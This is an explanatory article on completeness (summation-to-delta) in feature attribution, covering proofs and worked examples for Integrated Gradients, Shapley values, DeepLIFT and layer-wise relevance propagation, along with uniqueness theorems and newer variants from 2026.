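# Completeness and summation-to-delta: when attributions add up to the change in a model's output

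## What does it mean for attributions to add up to the change in output?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, and gives each feature of that input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number, called its attribution, for its part in the prediction. The attribution is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Some methods guarantee that the attributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on another input, which the user picks for comparison. This guarantee is usually called completeness.

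To write it down, let the model be a function f that turns n features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), into one number. For a classifier with many classes, f is the score of one class. The input of comparison is the reference, x′, which most of the literature calls the baseline. The method returns a vector of attributions φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), one per feature. The output change is Δ = f(x) − f(x′), and completeness is the equation

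φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′) = Δ.

A method is complete only if this equation holds for every input and every model the method covers. Most definitions require it to hold for any reference, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, require it only for one fixed reference. The definition in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) allows the reference to be a distribution of inputs, in which case f(x′) becomes an average output. When the equation fails, the sum of the attributions minus Δ is the completeness gap. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls this quantity the "completeness delta".

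The equation matters most when people use the output as a number and not just to pick a label. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method Integrated Gradients, gives the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If such a model estimates a premium of 900 for one customer and 600 for the reference customer, complete attributions divide the whole difference of 300 among the features. Completeness also makes totals for groups of features meaningful. For a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given protein, the paper reports that pairs of bonded atoms in one molecule made up 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

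### The linear case

Completeness is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each wᵢ is a fixed weight and b is a constant, the bias. Subtract the output on the reference from the output on the input. The bias occurs in both and cancels:

Δ = w₁(x₁ − x₁′) + … + wₙ(xₙ − xₙ′).

The right-hand side already has one term per feature, so the attribution φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), the weight times the feature's change, is complete. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which first described the DeepLIFT method, uses this calculation as its rule for the linear parts of a network.

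For f(x) = 5 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ with input (4, 1) and reference (1, 2), the outputs are 10 and 1, so Δ = 9. The first feature is 3 above its reference value and has a weight of 2, so its attribution is 6. The second has a negative weight, −3, but its attribution is +3 because its value is 1 below the reference. The bias gets no attribution, so the total is 6 + 3 = 9, which equals Δ.

Many other pairs also sum to 9, such as (9, 0) or (100, −91). Completeness alone cannot exclude them because it is a single equation in n unknowns, but adding sensitivity and linearity does. Sensitivity here means that a feature which never affects the model's output gets an attribution of zero. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and sensitivity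 together give that feature the whole output change and the others zero. A linear model is a sum of such one-feature models plus a constant, so by linearity each feature's attribution must be its weight times its change. Methods that meet all three conditions can therefore divide Δ differently only when the model is non-linear.

### Five names for nearly the same equation

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property "completeness" and note that earlier work on DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation had already recognised it as desirable. DeepLIFT's version is called summation-to-delta. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) state it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* for any neuron in the network and any set of earlier neurons that is necessary and sufficient to compute that neuron's activation. The contributions of the earlier neurons must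 sum to the change in the later neuron's activation between reference and input. Summation-to-delta is more general than completeness, which concerns only the network's input features and its output.

The name in SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, is local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

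where φ₀ is an offset that belongs to no feature. Set φ₀ = f(x′), move it to the other side, and the equation is completeness again. Lundberg and Lee use exactly this substitution to bring DeepLIFT into their framework. In SHAP itself the offset is the model's average output over the data, so the reference is a distribution and not one input. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP attribution comes out as wᵢ times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the formula of the linear case with the mean as reference. (Their statement of this result gives the offset as b alone. For the sum to come out, the offset has to be the output on the average input, which equals b only if the weighted means cancel.)

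Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff that a group of players earns together. Let v(S) be what a subset S of the players could earn alone, with v = 0 for the empty set. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the full group's payoff. For attribution, the players are the features, and one common choice for v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their values from x and the rest have their values from x′, minus f(x′). The full group's payoff is then f(x) − f(x′), so efficiency is the same condition as completeness.

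Conservation differs from the other properties because the attributions sum to the output f(x), not to the change Δ. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer. For a linear model, Bach and colleagues suggest giving each feature its weighted value plus an equal share of the bias, wᵢxᵢ + b/n. In the numerical example above, the first feature gets 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 and the second gets −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, which sum to the full output, 10. The second feature had a score of +3 when we divided the change from (1, 2) instead of the output, and both calculations are correct.

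The two totals, f(x) and f(x) − f(x′), are equal whenever f(x′) = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference on which the output is close to zero, so that users can read the attributions as a division of the output. This may be why the distinction often gets lost. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts all these properties into one notation, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all sum to the output change. This is inaccurate for relevance propagation, whose total is f(x), as their own axiom for it states.

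Some papers use "completeness" for properties that don't concern the sum of attributions in the equation above. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how little of a behaviour remains after disabling the part of a network thought to produce it (a circuit). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses it for whether a set of human-understandable concepts retains enough information to recover a model's outputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses it for whether a ranking puts all features in order.

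### Why there has to be a reference

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring attributions to sum to f(x) for every model, without a reference, contradicts sensitivity. If a model returns the same nonzero number c for every input, no feature affects its output. By sensitivity, every attribution is then zero, and so is their sum. But completeness without a reference requires the sum to be f(x) = c, which is not zero.

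Comparing the output with a reference removes this problem. The constant model returns c on both the input and the reference, so Δ = 0, and attributions of zero add up to the right total. If the attributions must add up to f(x) instead, they have to include the constant part of the output, which no feature produced. For example, the linear rule from relevance propagation gives each feature of the constant model a non-zero score of b/n, even though the features have no effect on the output.

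There is also a less formal reason for using a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause, and the reference represents that absence. For image models they suggest a black image. For text models they replace the words' numerical representations with a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual text but has worked well for them. Shrikumar and colleagues use zeros for handwritten digits, since zero is the background of those images. For DNA sequences they use the expected frequency of each of the four letters, or average the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. These choices depend on judgement about the subject matter, because completeness holds or fails relative to a reference but doesn't determine which reference to use.

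### Two small examples

Two functions of two features are enough to show most of what can go right or wrong with non-linear models, but two terms need defining first. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The gradient of f at a point is the list of its partial derivatives there, which are the rates at which the output changes when each feature alone moves by a tiny amount. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. ReLU has slope 1 for positive z, slope 0 for negative z, and no derivative at zero, so the gradient of a network with ReLUs can differ from point to point.

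| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
| Input | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Reference | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output on reference, on input | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Output change Δ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Example A comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who use it to illustrate saturation. The output equals x₁ + x₂ until that sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so both partial derivatives are zero. Resetting one feature to 0 doesn't change the output either, since f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are still 1. Neither feature seems to matter on its own, yet changing both from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. A complete method must give attributions that sum to 1. The two features have equal values and interchangeable roles, so ½ each is the natural split, though (1, 0) would also satisfy the equation.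 The required sum depends on the reference. If the reference is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), its output is already 1, so Δ for the same prediction is 0 and the attributions must sum to 0.

In example B the output is the smaller of the two features. A network can compute this minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 2) the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is x₁. A small change in x₂ has no effect there, which is why the gradient is (1, 0). But if x₂ had stayed at its reference value of 0, the output would have been 0 for any positive x₁. This leaves open whether x₂ is responsible for part of the change.

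Both (1, 0) and (½, ½) are complete, and both have defenders. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the same function at (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₁ and Shapley values give half to each input, and they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Shrikumar and colleagues, however, consider an all-or-nothing split misleading because the minimum depends on both inputs, and they added a rule to DeepLIFT that gives each feature half.

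## Why do Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add up?

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete for the same reason. Both methods start at the reference, move to the input step by step, and credit each change in the output to the features that moved. The output starts at f(x′) and ends at f(x), so the changes along the way sum to Δ. Integrated Gradients moves all features together in infinitely small steps. The Shapley calculation switches one feature at a time from its reference value to its input value and averages the results over every possible order.

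### The proof for Integrated Gradients

In example A, the gradient at the input misses the whole rise in the output. Integrated Gradients therefore uses the gradient at every point on the straight line from the reference to the input. These points are x′ + t(x − x′), where t runs from 0 to 1, and the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the line, so the attribution is the feature's change times that average slope. In a linear model the slope is always wᵢ, so the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), as above.

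To prove completeness, write the output along the line as a function of t alone, g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)). Then g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). As t goes from 0 to 1, feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − xᵢ′. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change is the sum of each partial derivative times the speed of its feature:

g′(t) = (x₁ − x₁′) ∂f/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − xₙ′) ∂f/∂xₙ,

with all derivatives taken at the point x′ + t(x − x′). Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is Δ. On the right, each term becomes the attribution of one feature. Hence φ₁ + … + φₙ = Δ.

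In example A, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (t, t). The output at these points is 2t until t = ½ and 1 after that. Both partial derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each feature has an average slope of ½ and an attribution of ½.

In example B, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) consists of the points (t, 2t). x₁ is smaller than x₂ at every point after the start, so the minimum is x₁ and the gradient is (1, 0). The attributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 2 × 0 = 0 for x₂.

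### Other paths give the same total

Nothing in the proof depends on the line being straight. Let γ(t) be any smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. Feature i now moves at the speed γᵢ′(t), which can vary, and its attribution is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt.

The chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus apply as before, so the attributions again sum to Δ. Sundararajan and colleagues call every method of this form a path method.

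The path does affect how much of the total each feature gets. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square, so they sum to 1. The straight line gives ½ to each feature, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂. A path that moves x₁ to 1 before moving x₂ has no area under it, so it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

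### What the proof needs from the model

The textbook version of the theorem assumes that f has a continuous gradient everywhere, but the slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore assumed only that f is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set with zero volume. Lerma and Lucas point out that this assumption is too weak and give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. It is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 but has slope 0 almost everywhere. For a one-feature model that computes this function, Δ is 1, but the integral of the slope is 0.

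Lerma and Lucas repair the proof with two conditions. One is that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a constant K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d. Cantor's staircase is not Lipschitz because, for any K, parts of it are steeper than K. If f is Lipschitz and the path is smooth, the output along the path is also Lipschitz as a function of t, and the fundamental theorem of calculus holds for all such functions. ReLU networks are Lipschitz because a linear layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, a ReLU never stretches them, and a finite chain of layers stretches them by at most the product of the factors. The maximum of two numbers is also Lipschitz, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

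The other condition is that f has a gradient at almost every point of the path. The Lipschitz condition doesn't guarantee this. The kinks of a ReLU network take up no volume, but a line has no volume either, so the whole path can lie along a kink. If the input in example B were (1, 1), the straight path would stay on x₁ = x₂, where the minimum has no partial derivatives, and Integrated Gradients would be undefined.

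A small change in the input near such a line can also cause a large change in the attributions. For example B, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99). The total hardly changes, but nearly all of it moves from the first feature to the second. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that networks with ReLU or maximum functions can produce such jumps. They also prove that the attributions change only gradually with the input if the model's gradient is Lipschitz.

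The Integrated Gradients attributions for a ReLU network don't depend on how one treats the kinks, as long as almost none of the path's length lies on them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as α grows. The attributions for the smoothed network then approach those for the original.

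### The proof for Shapley values

For Shapley values, the proof needs only addition and subtraction. Put the features in some order. Start with every feature at its reference value and switch them, one after another, to their values in the input. Let z₀ be the reference, z₁ the point after the first switch, and so on up to zₙ, which is the input. Each feature gets the change in output that its own switch caused. The sum of these changes is

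[f(z₁) − f(z₀)] + [f(z₂) − f(z₁)] + … + [f(zₙ) − f(zₙ₋₁)] = f(zₙ) − f(z₀) = Δ.

In this telescoping sum, every intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last output minus the first remains.

The Shapley value of a feature is the average of its changes over all n! orders. Since the changes sum to Δ in every order, the averages also sum to Δ, and this is efficiency. The same average is often written as a sum over subsets of features:

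φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output after switching the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In this version, absent features take their values from one reference. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls it Baseline Shapley.

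Two features have only two orders. In example A, the output is 0 at the reference and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In example B, the output is 0 at the reference, (1, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 2).

| | Example A: x₁, x₂ | Example B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Switch x₁ first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Switch x₂ first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values (average) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated Gradients | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |

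In example A, either feature is enough to raise the output, so whichever changes first gets all the credit. In example B, the output rises only when both features have changed, so whichever changes last gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½ in both examples. Integrated Gradients gives the same result in example A but not in example B, where x₂ stays ahead of x₁ along the whole line and so never limits the minimum. The Shapley calculation differs because it includes the point (1, 0), where x₂ limits the minimum.

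This proof doesn't require f to be smooth, so Shapley values also work for models without useful gradients, such as collections of decision trees. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Sundararajan and colleagues note that even a single order takes n evaluations of the model, which is 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. They found that Integrated Gradients typically needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation and still gives the exact total, because each order sums to Δ, but the individual attributions are then only estimates.

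The telescoping argument also works for any other choice of v, and the total is then v for all features minus v for none. SHAP, for example, defines v(S) as the model's average output over data in which the features in S have the same values as the input. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Their model has features x and y and returns y². The input x = 5, y = 5 gives an output of 25 and is very rare in the data. Nearly all other data points have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to single out the input and raise the average to 25, so whichever feature comes first gets about 22.5. Averaged over both orders, x and y each get about 11.25, which add up to the correct total even though the model doesn't use x.

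### Shapley values as an average over paths

Each order of switching features from their reference values to their input values traces a path along the edges of a box, with the reference and the input at opposite corners. Only one feature changes on each edge, so the path formula gives that feature the whole change in output along the edge. Shapley values are therefore the average of n! path methods, and the telescoping sum is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied one edge at a time.

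Baseline Shapley depends only on the model's outputs at the corners of the box, while Integrated Gradients depends only on how the model behaves along the diagonal. They still agree on some models. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) considers a product of k factors, each of which applies the same function h to a different feature that runs from 0 to 1. The features in such a product are interchangeable, so both methods must give them equal shares, and completeness fixes each share at (h(1)ᵏ − h(0)ᵏ)/k. By linearity, the methods also agree on any weighted sum of such products.

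For other products, the two methods can differ extremely. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take the function (x₁ − x₁′)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x₂′) and an input in which both features are 2 above the reference, so Δ = 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values give half to each feature. Integrated Gradients divides the total in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive, since x₁ enters the multiplication a hundred times and x₂ only once. But the equal split is also defensible, because resetting either feature to its reference value would bring the output to zero.

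### What completeness contributes to uniqueness

Several theorems show that only one method meets a list of conditions, and most of these lists include completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the sensitivity condition from the linear case, also called dummy. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.

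They took this result from an economic theorem about dividing the cost of a shared project. Lundstrom and colleagues show that it doesn't carry over to neural networks, because the theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall, and attributions can be negative. Without these assumptions, a path on which some feature reverses direction also meets all four conditions. Such a path can give a feature a negative attribution even if the model's output never falls as features move from the reference towards the input. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths by adding a condition, non-decreasing positivity, which requires all attributions for such a model to be zero or higher.

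With this condition added, the only methods left are averages over monotone paths, on which no feature ever turns back. Both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are of this kind, so it takes further conditions to separate them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several results of this type:

| Conditions besides completeness | What remains |
|---|---|
| Linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages over monotone paths |
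| The same three, a single path, symmetry, scale invariance | Integrated Gradients |
| Linearity, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated Gradients |
| Linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated Gradients |

Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that the model treats interchangeably, if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. Scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't affect the attributions. Proportionality requires attributions in proportion to the features' values when the reference is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. Symmetric monotonicity requires that one feature get at least as much attribution per unit of change as another if the output rises at least as steeply with the first as with the second everywhere between the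 reference and the input. The last row of the table is for smooth models. For ReLU networks, the theorem also needs non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't rely on derivatives.

Lerma and Lucas found other paths besides the straight line that satisfy symmetry, contradicting Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that symmetry alone singles out the straight line. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values, so a method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Adding scale invariance rules out such methods because it forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and reference.

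Completeness is needed in these theorems for two reasons. First, it fixes the scale. Doubling every Integrated Gradients attribution gives a method that still satisfies linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, so only completeness rules it out. Second, completeness determines the last attribution once the rest are known. In the proof for symmetric monotonicity, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare slopes to show that a method must agree with Integrated Gradients on all features of a product except possibly one. The remaining attribution must equal Δ minus the sum of the others, so it must agree as well.

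One characterisation in the paper derives completeness instead of assuming it. It requires that an attribution method divide products of powers in proportion to their exponents, as in the example with the hundredth power, and extend this division to other smooth functions through their Taylor approximations. Completeness follows because the proportions sum to 1.

Lundberg and Lee prove a uniqueness theorem for Shapley values too. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy local accuracy, give every missing feature zero, and satisfy consistency. Consistency means that if switching on a feature raises one model's output by at least as much as another's, whichever other features are already on, the feature's attribution in the first model must be at least as high as in the second.

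Integrated Gradients violates consistency, as a variant of example B shows. The functions min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/2 have the same outputs at all four corners of the box between (0, 0) and (1, 2), so every switch has the same effect in both. Consistency therefore requires both functions to have the same attributions, but Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for the minimum and (½, ½) for the product. The two uniqueness theorems don't contradict each other, because one set of conditions compares the effects of whole switches and the other compares slopes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

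### Completeness does not imply sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues also use a condition called sensitivity(a). If the input and the reference differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They argued that completeness implies this, since the only feature that changed must account for all of Δ. Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the argument, because completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but doesn't force the unchanged features to get zero. For example, a method that always gives all of Δ to the last feature in the list is complete, but it gives the first feature zero even when only that feature changed.

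The implication does hold for Integrated Gradients, because the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ in the formula is zero for every unchanged feature. It also holds for all other monotone paths, because an unchanged feature never moves along them. It can fail if the path moves an unchanged feature away from its starting value and back. For example, let f = x₁(1 − x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 0), so that Δ = 1 and only x₁ differs. One possible path raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and finally returns x₂ to 0. The output stays at 0 until the last stage, when it rises to 1 while only x₂ is moving. The attributions are therefore (0, 1), which sum to Δ even though x₁, the only feature that differs, gets zero.

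### Newer methods that regroup or redefine the total

Many variants of Integrated Gradients change either the reference or the path. Sarpong and Commey list the established variants as complete, including Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image. Three methods from 2026 depart further from the original method, and only one of them has attributions that still add up to the original total.

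*Causal Integrated Gradients*, from October 2026, deals with features that influence each other. In a cell, for example, one gene can produce a protein that controls the activity of another gene. If a model reads only the second gene, Integrated Gradients gives the first one nothing. The causal method takes a graph of which features influence which and splits each feature's movement along the path into a part that its causes explain and a part that they don't. For feature i, the attribution is

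φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ × ∂γᵢ/∂t dt + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ × ∂γⱼ/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dt dt.

The first term is the direct effect, where ∂γᵢ/∂t is the part of the feature's movement that its causes don't explain. The sum is the indirect effect through every feature j that i influences, and ∂γⱼ/∂xᵢ is how far j moves for each unit that i moves. A separate model, trained to predict each feature from its causes, supplies these rates.

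Suppose the model is f = x₂, and x₂ rises by 2 for every unit of x₁. The reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output changes by Δ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives (0, 3). The rise in x₁ accounts for 2 of the 3 units of increase in x₂, so the causal method gives (2, 1). This breaks the dummy condition by design, because x₁ gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

The total stays the same because the method only moves terms from one feature to another. By the chain rule, each feature's total change is its unexplained part plus the parts due to its causes. Substituting this into the path integral splits feature j's term into several pieces, and the method credits each explained piece to its cause. For longer chains of influence, the method follows a chosen number of links and includes everything beyond them in the last one, which also preserves the total. In practice,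 a finite sum replaces the integral, which adds a small numerical error.

The proof holds for any causal graph, including a wrong one. If the estimated influence of x₁ on x₂ were 5 instead of 2, the attributions would be (5, −2), which also sum to 3. Completeness therefore can't reveal a mistake in the graph, though some mistakes matter. The method's results got worse when its developers removed or reversed links, but adding false links did little harm.

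*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose attributions add up to a different total. The method averages Integrated Gradients over random references on the line between the original reference and the input. The attributions from each reference sum to f(x) minus the output at that reference, so the averages sum to f(x) minus the average output along the line. In example A that average output is ¾, and each feature gets ⅛ instead of ½.

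If the random references are spread evenly, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point of the line by t, so points near the original reference count for less. Kamalov and colleagues show that weights of this kind break ordinary completeness in general. They also prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, the variance of each attribution falls to a third. But the attributions shrink too. In a linear model they fall to half their size, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to about 58%, so the noise grows relative to the attributions.

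*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, June 2026) presents Reveal-IG, which replaces each point on the path, including both ends, with a probability distribution over inputs, called a probe. The path starts with a broad probe that contains little information about the input and ends with one concentrated around it. For images, each colour value of each pixel has a normal distribution. Its mean moves from 0 to the actual value, and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to a small final value, 0.25 in the main experiments.

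Let G(θ) be the model's average output over the probe with parameters θ, here the means and standard deviations. The proof for ordinary paths applies to G without change, with θ in place of the features. A feature's attribution is the part of the change in G that comes from its own mean and standard deviation, and the attributions sum to

G(θ_end) − G(θ_start).

The change in G, the model's average output under noise, is generally not f(x) − f(x′). For the one-feature model f = x², the average over a normal distribution is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. If the mean moves from 0 to 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25, G rises from 1 to 4.0625, so the attribution is 3.0625. Integrated Gradients with the reference 0 gives 4. Since the final probe still contains some noise, its average output can differ from the prediction f(x). Murphy and Shrestha also test a version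 that chooses the noise separately for each image and keeps the average score at 95% or more of the score without noise.

Reveal-IG uses a different path because a straight line can pick up behaviour far from the input. In one test, a small bump in the output of a two-feature function moved in a circle around the reference, always far from the input. The attributions from Integrated Gradients changed sharply when the bump crossed the line between the reference and the input. Those from Reveal-IG changed less, because averaging over a broad probe dilutes the bump, but they still changed.

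## How do DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation keep the total from layer to layer?

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values treat the model as a single function and evaluate it at many points. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the network's internal structure to pass a total back from the output, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input features. If no layer adds or loses anything, the features' scores sum to the total at the output. DeepLIFT passes back the output change Δ, while LRP passes back the output f(x), and this makes a large difference in networks with biases.

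### Contributions and multipliers

A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a bias, and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU. DeepLIFT treats the weighted sum and the non-linear function as separate steps. It runs the network once on the input and once on the reference, and records the value at every step. For any neuron y, Δy is its value on the input minus its value on the reference.

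The contribution C(x→t) is the part of Δt that the method credits to an earlier neuron x. Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier as the contribution divided by the change that made it:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

A multiplier is like a partial derivative, but it covers the whole change from the reference rather than an infinitely small one, so it can be non-zero where the derivative is zero.

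For a weighted sum, the linear rule sets each multiplier equal to the weight, and the bias cancels as in a linear model. For a non-linear function with one input, y = g(x), summation-to-delta requires the contribution of x to equal Δy, so the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, this division is numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

These rules cover single steps. To connect a neuron x to a more distant neuron z, DeepLIFT adds up the products of multipliers over all neurons yⱼ in the layer between them:

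m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z).

This chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so a single backward pass computes the multipliers of all features. Unlike the rule for derivatives, it is a choice rather than a theorem. In the 2016 version of the method, Shrikumar and colleagues derive it from an assumption that each neuron receives credit in proportion to its contributions to the neurons after it. In the 2017 version, they adopt it as a definition and justify it by showing that it preserves summation-to-delta.

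Example A, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), takes three steps:

| Step | On reference (0, 0) | On input (1, 1) | Change | Multiplier for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 for each feature |
| h = ReLU(s) | 1 | 0 | −1 | ½ |
| Output = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The multiplier from each feature to the output is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Each feature changed by 1, so each gets an attribution of ½. The gradient is zero here, but the Rescale rule uses the drop in the ReLU's output from 1 to 0.

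A fixed total can also make contributions hard to compare between inputs. Suppose the model is sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the reference (0, 0), the reference output is ½. At (100, 0) the output is almost 1, so x₁ gets about ½. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, but x₁ gets only about ¼ because the same ½ is split between x₁ and x₂. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the sum before the sigmoid, to which x₁ contributes 100 in both cases.

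### The proof by induction

DeepLIFT's completeness follows from summation-to-delta at each step. The claim is that the contributions of every layer's neurons to the output z sum to Δz. For the last layer before the output, this is summation-to-delta itself. Now suppose the claim holds for a layer with neurons yⱼ, and let xᵢ be the neurons of the layer before it. Their contributions to z sum to

Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ→z) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) m(yⱼ→z) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→z) Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ→yⱼ).

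The inner sum on the right adds up the contributions of all xᵢ to one neuron yⱼ, so by summation-to-delta it equals Δyⱼ. The right side then becomes Σⱼ Δyⱼ m(yⱼ→z), which equals Δz by assumption, so the claim also holds for the earlier layer. Repeating the argument down to the input features gives φ₁ + … + φₙ = Δ.

Each layer in the proof must contain every value needed to compute the output. If a connection skips a layer, as the one from x₁ does in example B, the value it carries has to count as part of that layer.

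The same result holds for a series of models in which each model's outputs are the next one's inputs, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) prove in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*. The models can be any mix of neural networks, decision trees and linear models, as long as the attributions for each model are complete. For example, a bank might decide on loans with a model that uses a credit score from another company's model. The bank can compute how much the score contributed to its decision, and the other company can divide that contribution among its own features, without either showing the other its model.

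Their proof implicitly assumes that any unchanged intermediate value gets a contribution of zero. No multiplier can turn a change of zero into anything else, and Chen and colleagues set the result of any division by zero to zero, so a non-zero contribution from an unchanged value would disappear from the total. The linear and Rescale rules meet this condition, and so do Shapley values with a single reference.

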